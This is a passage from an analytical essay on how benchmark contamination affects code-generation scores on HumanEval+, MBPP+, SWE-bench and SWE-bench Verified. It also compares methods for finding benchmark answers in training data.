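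MBPP+ also mixes the parts into which Google divided MBPP. The 427 hand-checked problems include 120 from the fine-tuning part, on which developers may train. EvalPlus has removed 49 of the 427. Even if all 49 came from the fine-tuning part, 71 problems from that part would remain, making up 19% of MBPP+. Developers can therefore train on about a fifth of the benchmark without breaking Google's rules.

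Researchers continue to use both extended sets. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models revise code over several rounds of dialogue, uses them with averages of 784 and 105 tests per problem.

### What more tests do about memorisation

*PrivCode++* (2026), a paper on privacy-preserving code generation, states that HumanEval+ and MBPP+ "reduce overfitting". This is true if overfitting means writing a program that fits only the published tests. The Woodall program is an example, and it would fail a test that included another Woodall number. A model that had memorised HumanEval's original test cases and returned the stored outputs would fail on new inputs too.

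More tests also catch recalled code that is wrong. If a model has learned OpenAI's original answer to the date problem and reproduces it exactly, it passes HumanEval and fails HumanEval+. A model that had memorised all 164 original reference solutions would score 100% on HumanEval but about 89% on HumanEval+, provided the new tests catch all 18 defects. The added tests can also catch faulty programs that a model has learned elsewhere, such as the prime-number functions that treat 1 as prime.

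Adding tests cannot show whether a model worked out a correct solution or recalled it, because a correct solution passes them all either way. HumanEval+ uses the same prompts as HumanEval, apart from occasional repairs, so a model that saw the right answer to problem 58 in training could still recall it from the function name and description. That answer sorts `[6, 8, 1]` correctly and handles every other input as well, so it would pass even a thousand tests.

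Differential testing may even favour memorisation. EvalPlus runs its corrected reference solutions to compute the expected outputs, and it distributes those solutions with the data. A model that has memorised one of them will match every expected output and should meet the time limit. A model that writes its own program could fail because it read an ambiguous description differently or chose a slower method. Extra tests can therefore widen the gap between a contaminated model and an equally capable one that never saw the solutions.

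EvalPlus does not claim to be a remedy for contamination. A note on its leaderboard says model providers are responsible for avoiding contamination and warns that training on similar data can affect results. To interfere with recall, a benchmark has to change the prompts, as some later ones do.

### Why a drop does not measure contamination

It is tempting to compare a model's two scores and treat a large drop on HumanEval+ as a sign that the model had memorised HumanEval. But the drop measures only how many programs passed the old tests and failed the new ones. Let r be the share of all problems that a model passes on the old tests with recalled code, and w the share that it passes with code it worked out. If fractions f_r and f_w of these programs fail the added tests, then:

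$$\text{drop} = r f_r + w f_w$$

Suppose a model that has never seen HumanEval solves 80% of it under the old tests. If 12% of those programs are faulty, its score falls under the new tests by 0.80 × 0.12, or 9.6 percentage points. Suppose a second model also scores 80%, but recalls correct solutions to 50% of the problems and works out only 30%. At the same fault rate for the programs it works out, this contaminated model's score falls by less, 0.30 × 0.12, or 3.6 points.

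If the second model had instead memorised OpenAI's original solutions, about 11% of the programs it recalled would be faulty. Its score would drop by 9.1 points, which is almost the same as the drop for the model with no exposure, so we could not distinguish these two models by the size of the drop.

This is also a problem for how EvalPlus's project page interprets the drop. According to the page, a small drop means a model writes rigorous code and a large one means its code is fragile. That is reasonable for models that have not seen the problems, but for the others, a small drop may only mean that they memorised correct answers.

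A score can also drop for reasons other than contamination or faulty logic, such as the stricter time limits. Uniyal, Singh and colleagues found in *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language* that MBPP's tests and instructions are poorly aligned, so a program can follow the description and still fail. They list contamination as a separate problem, because MBPP's exact wording appears in training data.

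*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* provides data on four recent base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a problem and counted how many other HumanEval problems it wrote out in full, with the original reference solution.

| Model | Problems written out | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
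| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 76.4% | 70.7% | 5.6 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 88.7% | 77.7% | 11.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 98.8% | 84.6% | 14.2 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 15.2 |

The two models that wrote out most of HumanEval also have the largest drops, and recalling flawed original solutions may be part of the reason. But Hy3 wrote out fewer problems than DeepSeek and dropped almost twice as far. MiMo wrote out eleven times as many problems as Hy3, yet its drop is only about 3 points larger. A reader could not tell from the two scores alone which models had memorised the benchmark. Even with the additional tests in HumanEval+, MiMo and ERNIE remain about 7 points ahead of Hy3 and 14 points ahead of DeepSeek.

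## Problems taken from public repositories: SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

HumanEval and MBPP consist of tasks that require short, standalone functions, while professional programmers spend much of their time changing large existing programs. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public records of such work on GitHub. A GitHub issue is a post that reports a bug or requests a feature. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the maintainers can discuss, test and merge into the official version. Many pull requests name the issue they resolve, so a benchmark maker can pair a real problem with an accepted solution.

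### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues started from a list of the Python packages with the most downloads in August 2023, checked that their licences allowed free use, and chose 12 projects, including Django, the plotting library matplotlib and the machine learning library scikit-learn. They wanted popular projects because these tend to be better maintained, with clear rules for contributors and more thorough tests. Together the 12 projects had 93,139 pull requests, which a program then filtered in two rounds.

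In the first round, the program kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. To find the issue, it searched the title, description and commit messages for phrases such as "fixes #24". To find the tests, it looked for changed files with a word such as "test" in their path. This left 11,407 candidates. The same path rule split each pull request into the task's tests (changes to test files) and the gold patch (all other changes).

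In the second round, the program installed each candidate's project as it stood just before the pull request, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the gold patch and ran them again. About half of the candidates were removed because they crashed or failed to install. The program also dropped any candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, because its tests could not show whether the issue had been resolved. This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the original pull requests. Django supplied 850 of the tasks, more than a third.

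Jimenez and colleagues also tried to exclude tests that call a function or class introduced by the gold patch, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. They looked for the Python errors `ImportError` and `AttributeError` in the first test run. An unknown parameter causes a `TypeError` instead, so this check does not catch tasks like the Django one described earlier, whose tests require a parameter named `edit_only`.

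### What the model receives and how its patch is marked

The model receives the issue text, which averages 195 words, and the project's code from before the fix. Jimenez and colleagues left out comments posted after the pull request's first commit because they could reveal the solution.

An average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests, far more than the models of 2023 could read at once. The researchers therefore used BM25, a standard search method that ranks files by the words they share with the issue, to choose which files to show the model. They also tried an easier setup, "oracle" retrieval, in which the model gets exactly the files that the gold patch changes. The model answers with a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. A typical gold patch changes about 15 lines in a single function.

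A program marks the answer by applying the patch, adding the hidden tests and running them. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human repair and passed after it, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests passed both times and serve as regression tests. A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests, and the patch has to pass them all.

In the oracle arrangement, Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote 136 patches that passed every fail-to-pass test, but 26 of them failed regression tests, which left 110 resolved tasks. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can still count as a success if it breaks code that those files don't test. Many tasks also have few tests of the fix itself. About 60% of tasks have a single fail-to-pass test, while even MBPP has three tests per problem.

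### A worked task: django__django-11099

Websites built with Django use a validator to decide which usernames to accept. Django has two of these, one for plain English letters and one for letters from any alphabet, and both used the same regular expression, a pattern that text has to match:

`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The square brackets list the permitted characters, which are letters, digits, the underscore (all covered by `\w`) and four punctuation marks. The plus sign means "one or more of these", and `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the text. However, `$` in Python also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, as Grosse explains in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, the issue behind this task. The validators therefore accepted "alice" followed by a line break, which is not a permitted character.

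Grosse's post also contains a solution, the pattern `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`. In Python, `\Z` matches only at the very end of the text. The developer who took on the repair found that `\A` and `^` behave identically here and went back to `^`. The gold patch therefore makes one small change, once in each validator:

```diff
- regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+ regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

To distinguish the old code from the new, a test has to give a validator a name ending in a line break and expect an error. The old pattern accepts the name, so the test fails before the repair and passes after it. Django keeps its password-rule tests in the same file (see Debian's *test_validators.py*), so SWE-bench runs those too, as regression tests.

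*XYEval* (2026), which studies how coding agents respond to bad advice, gives the agent a false hint that the validators work properly and that the login forms should remove the line break instead. A patch that followed this hint would leave both validators unchanged, so any test that calls them directly would still fail.

Correct patches can differ from the human one. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes an agent that fixed this bug with both `\A` and `\Z`, as Grosse had proposed. The wording differs from the gold patch, but the validators behave the same way. The `\A` suggests that the agent took its answer from the issue rather than from Django's current code, which has `^`. Writing `^` would have been poor evidence of recall, because keeping it is also the smallest change that works.

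The answer to this task has long been public, so it was very probably in the training data of any model trained on GitHub. But the issue practically contains the answer, so exposure can hardly inflate the score here. Exposure matters much more in tasks where the issue describes only a symptom and the programmer has to find the cause.

### Answers that were public before the benchmark

Every SWE-bench answer was public before the benchmark existed, because the pipeline accepts only changes that maintainers had already merged into a public project. A developer who trains a model on GitHub code can therefore expose it to the answers without downloading SWE-bench. HumanEval's reference solutions, by contrast, were written for the benchmark, so there was no HumanEval file for a model to train on before its release.

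Choosing popular projects makes exposure more likely. The corrected username pattern is in Django's repository, its online documentation and every installed copy of a recent version. The Debian operating system project also republishes Django's source code and tests. Carlini and colleagues found that models memorise text more readily when the training data repeats it, and code from a widely used package is likely to be repeated often. A rarely used package would have fewer copies online, but its tests would probably be weaker, and SWE-bench cannot mark answers without tests.

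The public copies usually show the repaired file, but a SWE-bench answer has to be a patch, and Jimenez and colleagues suspect that models rarely see patches in training. A model that had memorised the current version of a file would need to work out how it differs from the old one to write a patch, so it might find it easier to write out the whole file. But when the researchers asked for whole files, Claude 2 resolved 2.2% of the tasks, compared with 4.8% with patches. Even on the shorter half of the tasks, it resolved 3.9% with whole files and 7.8% with patches. This is some evidence that Claude 2 wasn't simply reciting later versions, though a longer answer also leaves more room for mistakes.

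SWE-bench's tasks are realistic but not new. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes SWE-bench Verified as a test of real-world coding skills and rates its contamination risk as high. Both follow from taking tasks out of well-known public projects. Newly written problems can be familiar too, since HumanEval includes exercises such as `is_prime`. Most SWE-bench repairs are far more obscure, so remembering one gives a model a larger advantage than remembering `is_prime`, which it can usually work out from general knowledge of Python.

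### The case for real repositories

The strongest reason for accepting this trade in 2023 was that short functions no longer challenged the best models. GPT-4 had solved 88.4% of HumanEval under the original tests, but it resolved only 1.7% of the tasks in a 25% subset of SWE-bench, even when given the right files. Unlike HumanEval, SWE-bench requires a model to find the relevant lines in a large codebase and change them without breaking anything else.

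When BM25 chose the files, the best score in the original paper was Claude 2's 1.96%, or 45 of 2,294 tasks. In April 2024, six months after releasing the benchmark, the same group released SWE-agent, which lets a model work through a task in many steps. It scored 12.47%, according to the SWE-bench website.

Jimenez and colleagues have two replies to the worry about exposure. One is that anyone can rerun the pipeline on issues newer than a model's training cutoff. This does not protect the published benchmark, whose 2,294 tasks stay the same while cutoffs move forward. New tasks also arrive slowly. Between 2019 and 2022, the 12 projects yielded roughly 400 a year, so an evaluator who waited six months after a cutoff would have about 200. With that many tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

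The researchers' other reply was to compare tasks from before 2023 with tasks from 2023, using oracle retrieval. If models were reproducing repairs from their training data, they should do worse on the recent tasks, which the data is less likely to cover. The researchers also fine-tuned their own model, SWE-Llama, in two sizes. To avoid contamination, they used 19,000 issues and pull requests from 37 other projects, although CodeLlama, the model they started from, had already been trained on public code.

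| Model | Tasks from before 2023 | Tasks from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 4.87% | 4.23% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.49% | 0.77% |
| GPT-4 (a quarter of the tasks) | 1.96% | 0.0% |
| SWE-Llama 7b | 2.95% | 3.46% |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 3.98% | 3.85% |

Two models did slightly better on the newer tasks, two did slightly worse, and GPT-4's score fell to zero. Jimenez and colleagues call the result "largely promising" and conclude that models are unlikely to cheat by generating a more recent version of the code.

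The numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. Only 244 tasks date from 2023, and Claude 2 resolved about ten of them. Even if its true success rate were 3 points higher on the older tasks, a difference of more than half its score, a table like this could easily result. GPT-4's zero is equally uninformative, because its subset included only 61 tasks from 2023, and a model with a constant success rate of 1.96% would fail all 61 about 30% of the time. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. Its breakdown by year covers 2,140 tasks instead of 2,294 and gives Claude 2 a score of 4.51% for 2023.

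The dividing date does not suit every model either. Training data for the versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT in the comparison mostly ended in September 2021, so the tasks from 2022 were largely new to them as well. Four of the ten tasks GPT-4 resolved were from 2022. It could hardly have memorised those repairs, which slightly supports the researchers' position, but ten successes are too few for a firm conclusion.

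Oracle retrieval also hides one way memorisation could help. A model that has memorised which file a repair changed has an advantage when it must search thousands of files, but not when it is given the right file at the start.

The comparison therefore makes it unlikely that recall accounted for most of the successes of the models tested, which solved very few tasks, but it can't rule out a substantial contribution. It is even weaker evidence about later models, which are larger and solve far more. Researchers can't repeat the comparison on the same tasks for models whose training data runs past October 2023, because every task predates those models' cutoffs.

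### What the review for SWE-bench Verified removed

By August 2024, the best systems scored 20% on SWE-bench. OpenAI was using the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework to judge how well its models could act on their own. It found that some tasks were hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to programming skill. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a review that OpenAI carried out with the benchmark's creators.

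OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Its own engineers had first carefully labelled 50 tasks, and every reviewer had to pass a test based on these. Reviewers did not need to know a project beforehand but had time to learn it. Three reviewers rated each task from 0 to 3 on two possible faults, an issue that was too vague and fail-to-pass tests that would reject valid solutions. They also estimated how long the fix would take an experienced engineer.

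OpenAI removed a task if any one of its three reviewers gave it a rating of 2 or 3. If each reviewer wrongly objected to one sound task in ten, independently of the others, this rule would remove 27% of the sound tasks. OpenAI accepts that the filter probably removed too many tasks, but considers this worthwhile for the confidence it gives in those that remained.

Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these or other serious problems, which left about 540. It kept as many as possible of the tasks expected to take over an hour and chose the rest of the 500 at random from the easier ones. SWE-bench Verified has 196 tasks that should take less than 15 minutes to repair and only 45 that should take more than an hour.

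One of OpenAI's examples comes from scikit-learn. A user noticed that the library ignores a setting called `copy` and asked whether they had missed something. The maintainers had decided to phase the setting out instead of making it work, which is the obvious repair. The hidden test requires the exact warning they agreed on in the pull request discussion, including the version numbers 0.22 and 0.24, but the model does not see that discussion.

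A skilled programmer would almost certainly fail this task, while a model that had memorised a later version of scikit-learn might pass it. Such unfair tests give contaminated models their largest advantage, so removing them probably reduced score inflation a little. It also removed useful evidence of memorisation, because a model that produces the exact warning when the task description doesn't include it has almost certainly recalled it.

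OpenAI also worked with the original SWE-bench team on new software that runs each task in a container, an isolated copy of the environment the task needs. Before this, a faulty installation could make tests fail regardless of what the model wrote.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the rise could come from a larger share of easy tasks. However, when OpenAI grouped the tasks by difficulty, scores also rose within the groups, most clearly for the easier ones. This would be expected if the review had removed impossible tasks at every level.

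These scores also give a rough estimate of GPT-4o's success rate on the tasks that the review rejected. About 31.7% of the tasks survived. If GPT-4o solves 33.2% of those, they contribute 10.5 points to its overall 16%. The remaining 5.5 points must come from the other 68.3% of tasks, which implies a success rate of about 8% on tasks that at least one reviewer considered seriously flawed. Many of these may have been sound tasks that the strict rule rejected, but GPT-4o may have remembered what the tests required in some of them, and the scores alone cannot separate the two explanations.

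### Why the review did not reduce exposure

The reviewers judged whether a task was clear and fair, not whether a model had seen the answer. The username task could meet both criteria even though Django's documentation contains the solution, because its issue states the cause and the fix, and a fair test is easy to write. SWE-bench Verified keeps the original gold patches, so its answers were as public as before. By August 2024, SWE-bench itself had also been public for ten months.

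OpenAI warned in its announcement of SWE-bench Verified that models trained on internet text are "likely to be contaminated on the tasks". But its main concern was that faulty tasks made models look less capable than they were. Fixing that problem did not correct for contamination, which makes models look more capable than they are.

OpenAI could have run the pipeline again and reviewed newer issues instead. If the 12 projects yield about 400 tasks a year and 31.7% again pass review, this would produce fewer than 130 reviewed tasks a year, and three developers would have to read each of the 400 candidates. Jimenez and colleagues had said that their pipeline needs "minimal human intervention", which is true of collecting tasks but not of checking that they are fair.

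In February 2026, OpenAI described SWE-bench Verified as "increasingly contaminated" and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI says that SWE-bench Pro's tasks also come from the history of existing repositories, some of them private.

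## Benchmark answers found in training data

Published benchmark answers can affect a model's score only if they were in its training data. Some developers publish that data, so researchers can search it for benchmark tasks and solutions. How much they find depends heavily on what they count as a match.

### Ways to compare programs

This function counts the even numbers in a list:

```python
def count_even(nums):
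    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += 1
    return total
```

Suppose a training file contains the same function with different variable names:

```python
def count_even(data):
    found = 0
    for x in data:
        if x % 2 == 0:
            found += 1
    return found
```

An exact search for the first function misses the second. Developers who clean large training sets mostly use n-gram matching, which looks for runs of n consecutive tokens that two texts share. If each name, number and symbol counts as one token, the longest run these functions share is `% 2 == 0:`, with five tokens. A search for runs of eight therefore misses the copy, while a search for runs of five finds it but also flags every other program that tests for even numbers this way. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes the same trade-off.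 The models' developers raised the run length for benchmark questions from their tool's default of five to eight, and acknowledge that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

Edit similarity is a less strict measure, based on how many single-character changes turn one text into the other. Here 22 of the 117 characters change, so the functions are about 81% alike. Longer variable names would lower that figure without changing what the program does.

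Structural matching ignores names. A parser turns each program into a syntax tree, which records that the function sets a variable to 0, loops over its input, tests a remainder, adds 1 and returns the result. The two programs have identical trees. But a programmer could also write the body as `return sum(1 for n in nums if n % 2 == 0)`, which does the same thing but has a different tree. To find such a match, a search has to compare what the programs do, and recent studies use language models for this.

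Researchers also have to decide which part of a task to search for. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for 46 terabytes of web text and used it to look for benchmark questions. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces, one starting at each word, and called the question "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces occurred in the text and "suspicious" if 20% to 80% did. This method works less well for short questions. The MBPP prompt "Write a python function to find the last digit of a given number." yields only four pieces, so a single chance match makes it "suspicious".

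Riddell and colleagues searched for solutions instead. They argue that having seen only the question in training is unlikely to help a model, because it is given the question anyway and only has to produce the answer.

### Overlap with HumanEval and MBPP

Riddell and colleagues searched code from two public training sets: the 95-gigabyte GitHub section of the Pile, a general text collection, and the 60 gigabytes of Python in StarCoderData, a filtered version of The Stack. They also tested three families of models trained on these sets. Pythia and CodeGen-NL were trained on the Pile, and StarCoderBase was trained on StarCoderData.

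For each problem, a program moved a window the length of the reference solution through the files, one character at a time, and computed the edit similarity at every position. The researchers estimated that searching StarCoderData's Python files for MBPP alone would take 520,000 processor hours. Structural comparison is slower still, so they ran it only on the 500 closest passages for each problem, with the plagiarism detector Dolos. The final score is the higher of the two similarities, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the share of problems whose best match reached each level.

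| Best match | HumanEval in the Pile | HumanEval in StarCoderData | MBPP in the Pile | MBPP in StarCoderData |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2% | 18.9% | 3.6% | 20.8% |
| Above 90 | 15.9% | 39.6% | 6.9% | 32.2% |
| Above 80 | 29.9% | 63.4% | 11.4% | 50.8% |

Riddell and colleagues call a solution "seen" only if it scores 100. With a cut-off of 80, the shares would be two to three times as high. All three model families scored higher on problems with close matches, although that alone does not show that exposure raised their scores.

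The Pile dates from 2020 and both benchmarks came out in 2021, so matches in the Pile cannot be copies of the published benchmarks. A match in StarCoderData could be either older code or a copy of a benchmark, because its source, The Stack, contains code from 2015 to 2022. However, The Stack had already been through a text-matching filter for HumanEval and MBPP, which should have removed most verbatim copies. Of the 31 HumanEval problems with a perfect match in StarCoderData, 16 also have one in the Pile, so code resembling their solutions was public before the benchmark was released. The same is true of only 2 of the 104 MBPP problems with a perfect match in StarCoderData. The other 102 matches are not necessarily newer, because the Pile's GitHub section covers many programming languages and probably contains much less Python than StarCoderData.

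Many of the perfect matches are weaker evidence that the answers are in the training data than they appear. Eight HumanEval solutions have ten or more perfect matches in the Pile. Seven of them are a single line, such as `return x + y`, and the eighth is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. One of the single-line solutions is for the unscrambling problem that Codex almost never got right. It applies the scrambling function a second time, which undoes the scrambling because three rotations return a group of three characters to its original order. The code counted as a match, `encodedValue(encode(value))`, resembles the solution only in nesting one function call inside another.

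MBPP has similar cases. One reference solution counts the positive numbers in a list, and Dolos gave a perfect similarity score to a function that counts numbers less than or equal to zero. The two syntax trees have the same shape, but the comparison is reversed.

The search also missed some solutions, because it covered only parts of each training set and looked for one reference solution per problem, although most problems have several good ones. Riddell and colleagues therefore present their shares as minimum figures. Given the false matches, I would read the shares as rough estimates that could be too high or too low.

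A second search of StarCoder's training data found much less leakage. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) checked 83 software engineering benchmarks and identified leaked copies of 3 HumanEval problems (1.8%) and 4 MBPP problems (0.4%). The team used MinHash, a fast way to estimate how much two texts overlap, and then had people check the results. The program flags a benchmark task and a training file if the Jaccard similarity of their two-token runs exceeds 0.7. Jaccard similarity is the number of runs the two texts share divided by the number of distinct runs in both texts combined.

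That threshold explains much of the gap. Suppose a solution has 40 different runs and someone pasted it unchanged into a file that has 400 runs in total. The similarity is 40/400, or 0.1, so the program does not flag the pair. MinHash finds a short function only if it makes up most of the file. The remaining matches are more trustworthy, however, because two experienced programmers reviewed every flagged pair and confirmed only 1,950 of 6,691 across all the benchmarks.

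### Overlap with SWE-bench

Zhou and colleagues found much more overlap for SWE-bench. They confirmed leaks for 220 tasks, or 8.7% of the roughly 2,520 in their copy, which is larger than the usual test set of 2,294. In SWE-bench Verified, 53 of 500 tasks had leaked, or 10.6%. The average for the Python benchmarks in the study was 4.8%. StarCoder's training code dates from 2022 or earlier and SWE-bench came out in October 2023, so these leaks also predate the benchmark's release.

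These figures look low for a benchmark whose answers had all been public. Part of the reason is again that whole texts were compared. A Django file that contains the repaired line may share little else with the benchmark task, so MinHash would miss it. Some repairs also date from 2023, too late for this training set.

On the other hand, a confirmed match does not always mean that the model saw the answer. Zhou and colleagues say that a SWE-bench task consists mainly of the issue, the old code and the repaired code, and they attribute the overlap to GitHub issues in the training data. A model that saw only the issue or the old code during training would have seen only what the test provides anyway. The number of tasks whose repair StarCoder saw could therefore be higher or lower than 220.

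The study does not list EvalPlus separately, but HumanEval+ and MBPP+ reuse the same problems and so largely share their exposure.

### Equivalents in different words

All of these searches start from the wording or structure of a known text. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that rewritten tasks easily get past such searches. They had a language model rewrite HumanEval with different names, coding style and implementations, and translate it into other programming languages. They tested several detection methods on 200 pairs, half rewritten versions of the same problem and half random.

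Matching runs of ten tokens worked perfectly on unchanged copies but found none of the rewritten ones. Comparing embeddings worked better on rewritten copies. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. This method had F1 scores of 0.90 to 0.94 on rewritten Python but only 0.44 to 0.77 on translations into C. An F1 score of 1 means a method found every true match with no false alarms, and 0 means it found none. The best method used embeddings to find the closest candidates, then asked GPT-4 whether each was a version of the same problem. It scored at least 0.97 in every language tested.

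Training on such rewritten tasks can raise a model's score nearly as much as training on the originals. When Yang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama on rewritten Python versions of HumanEval, its HumanEval score rose from 36.0% to 81.1%.

Yang and colleagues then applied their method to real training sets. In a 2.4-gigabyte sample of StarCoderData, they found equivalents of 26 HumanEval problems (15.9%). In CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises generated by an OpenAI model, they found 21 (12.8%). They call all of these "rephrased samples", which implies that someone started from HumanEval, but the matches do not establish that. One of their examples from CodeAlpaca asks for the sum of all numbers from 1 to n, which is among the most common beginner programming exercises. A model could easily have produced it without having seen HumanEval.

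Spiesberger and colleagues used the same two steps on a much larger scale. They computed embeddings for 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each benchmark problem, they took candidates from the 0.1% of training items with the most similar embeddings and had Google's Gemini judge whether each was a semantic duplicate. They found duplicates for every MBPP test problem and for 76% of a set of Codeforces problems. In one pair, the task is to write a function that flattens a nested list. MBPP's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while the training document's function calls itself on every inner list.

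The 100% figure for MBPP is weaker evidence than it sounds. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. If it made independent errors at that rate on 100 candidates, a problem without any duplicates would still have a 99.7% chance of getting at least one:

$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^{100} \approx 0.997$$

A second, stronger model reviewed the flagged pairs to reduce false alarms. Better evidence is that the judge accepted 40% of the MBPP candidates as duplicates, far more than false alarms could explain, and that the closest candidate was a duplicate for about 90% of the problems. It therefore seems safe to conclude that nearly every MBPP problem has equivalents in Olmo 3's data.

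If 40% of the closest 0.1% of training items are duplicates, roughly 4 in 10,000 items duplicate any given MBPP problem. At that rate, Olmo 3's main fine-tuning set, with 2 million examples, would contain about 800 duplicates of each problem. This is hard to call a leak in the ordinary sense, because a set of beginner exercises with no connection to MBPP would contain many of the same tasks.

Standard filters remove almost none of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues tried seven filters, including those that OpenAI described for GPT-4 and Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.5, on the duplicate pairs they had found. The filter that matches runs of 13 tokens removed 0.10% of the MBPP pairs, and all seven together removed 0.57%.

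A plain yes or no hides large differences between such pairs. Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *TRACER*, therefore sort them into four categories. Suppose the benchmark asks for the largest number in a list:

- A training task that asks for the same thing in other words is functionally identical.
- One that also asks for the number's position is nearly identical.
- Tasks with different aims that need the same algorithm have shared logic.
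- Everything else is unrelated.

TRACER first rewrites all task descriptions in a uniform style. It then uses embeddings to discard clearly different pairs, has a language model assign a category to the rest, and drops trivial tasks. Di and colleagues tested it on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new problems, against three sets of training exercises, one of which was CodeAlpaca. They labelled 540 pairs by hand:

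| Category | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical | 29 | 5.4% |
| Nearly identical | 108 | 20.0% |
| Shared logic | 128 | 23.7% |
| Unrelated | 275 | 50.9% |

Di and colleagues drew the pairs only from those with fairly similar embeddings, so these shares are not contamination rates. The labels are useful for comparing detection methods. TRACER reached an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.65 for a version of Riddell and colleagues' method and 0.29 for Yang and colleagues'. Yang and colleagues' method produced no false positives but found only 17% of the 265 related pairs.

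This comparison is a little unfair to the older methods because it counts shared logic as contamination, while Yang and colleagues were looking for versions of the same problem. But their method found only 17% of the 265 pairs, or about 45. Even if all 45 were among the 137 identical or nearly identical pairs, it would have found only a third of those. Its near-perfect score on HumanEval in 2023 came from pairs that were either deliberate rewrites or random, which are much easier to tell apart.

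### When a match does not mean contamination

Some matches arise by chance, because two people who solve the same simple problem often write the same code. For example, *CIDR* (2026), which describes a collection of industrial source code, removed every file that shared a run of 13 tokens with a solution from HumanEval+, MBPP+ or translations of the original HumanEval and MBPP. It removed 907 of 404,720 files, 380 of them because of a single common way of splitting a list in PHP. Only 31 files matched HumanEval+ and 26 matched MBPP+. *CIDR* describes most of the removals as near-matches rather than copied solutions.

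Short questions also cause overlap between benchmarks and training data. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) introduces a benchmark for finding code in a language used in business software. In one of its test sets, 46 questions also appeared word for word in the training data. All were generic titles of at most 12 words, such as "Copy an array".

TRACER's last step is meant to deal with such cases. It excludes tasks that correspond to a single built-in function, such as finding the length of a list, and this removed 18.6% of the flagged pairs. The rule makes sense, but it leaves in many stock exercises. For example, one pair given in TRACER matches a HumanEval problem about checking whether brackets are balanced with a training exercise on the same task. Programming courses have long used this exercise, so the pair shows that the model could train on the task, but not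 that anyone copied it from HumanEval.

A match between a benchmark solution and training data is much stronger evidence of a shared source when the solution is longer and more unusual. Two programmers may well both write `return x + y`, but they are unlikely to independently write the same fifteen-line repair to Django with the same variable names. A confirmed SWE-bench match that includes the repair is therefore stronger evidence than an MBPP match.

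Even a genuine match between a benchmark answer and the training data does not show that the model can recall the answer. One MBPP problem asks for the "closest smaller number than n", and its reference solution is `N - 1`. Riddell and colleagues found ten or more perfect matches for this solution in StarCoderData, yet StarCoderBase wrote a function that rounds most numbers down to a multiple of ten. They suggest that such a simple line appears in too many contexts for the model to connect it with this description.

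Developers do not publish the training data for most leading models, so outsiders cannot run any of these searches and have to rely on what the developers report. According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 states that 25% of HumanEval was in the training data, counting a shared run of 50 characters as a match. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether a broader search would have found more. *K2-Horizon* reports that contamination is rare in all of its data, but its search would have missed the renamed function described at the start of this section.

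When a model's training set is closed, Zhou and colleagues recommend searching the largest open training set instead. If an answer appears many times in public code, it is probably also in the training set of a closed model trained on public code. Failing to find an answer in the open set is much less reliable evidence that the closed set lacks it, because the closed set may include licensed material, more recent web pages or text that other models generated. Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed training sets to contain more equivalents than Olmo 3's, since developers now often have models rewrite existing data on a large scale.

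## Contamination caused by publishing a benchmark

Some of the overlap between benchmarks and training data exists because programmers had published similar code before the benchmarks were created. Publishing a benchmark adds to this overlap, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways this happens: developers scrape the benchmark's files, collect blog posts and solution write-ups, fine-tune on exercises that resemble the benchmark, or deliberately include its tasks to raise a score. Developers can do the first three without intending to cheat.

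### Copies of a single HumanEval problem

HumanEval's first problem, `has_close_elements`, is to write a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. For the list `[1.0, 2.8, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0]` and the threshold 0.3, the function should return `True`, because 2.8 and 3.0 differ by 0.2. OpenAI's reference solution compares every number with every other number in two nested loops.

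OpenAI keeps the HumanEval problems on GitHub in a compressed file, which a program that collects only plain text would skip. But other people have unpacked it. Santilli, for example, explains on a personal website how to list the problems and prints the first one in full. The documentation of EvalScope, a tool for testing models, uses the same problem as its sample. People who need an example tend to take the first one, so this problem probably has more copies than most.

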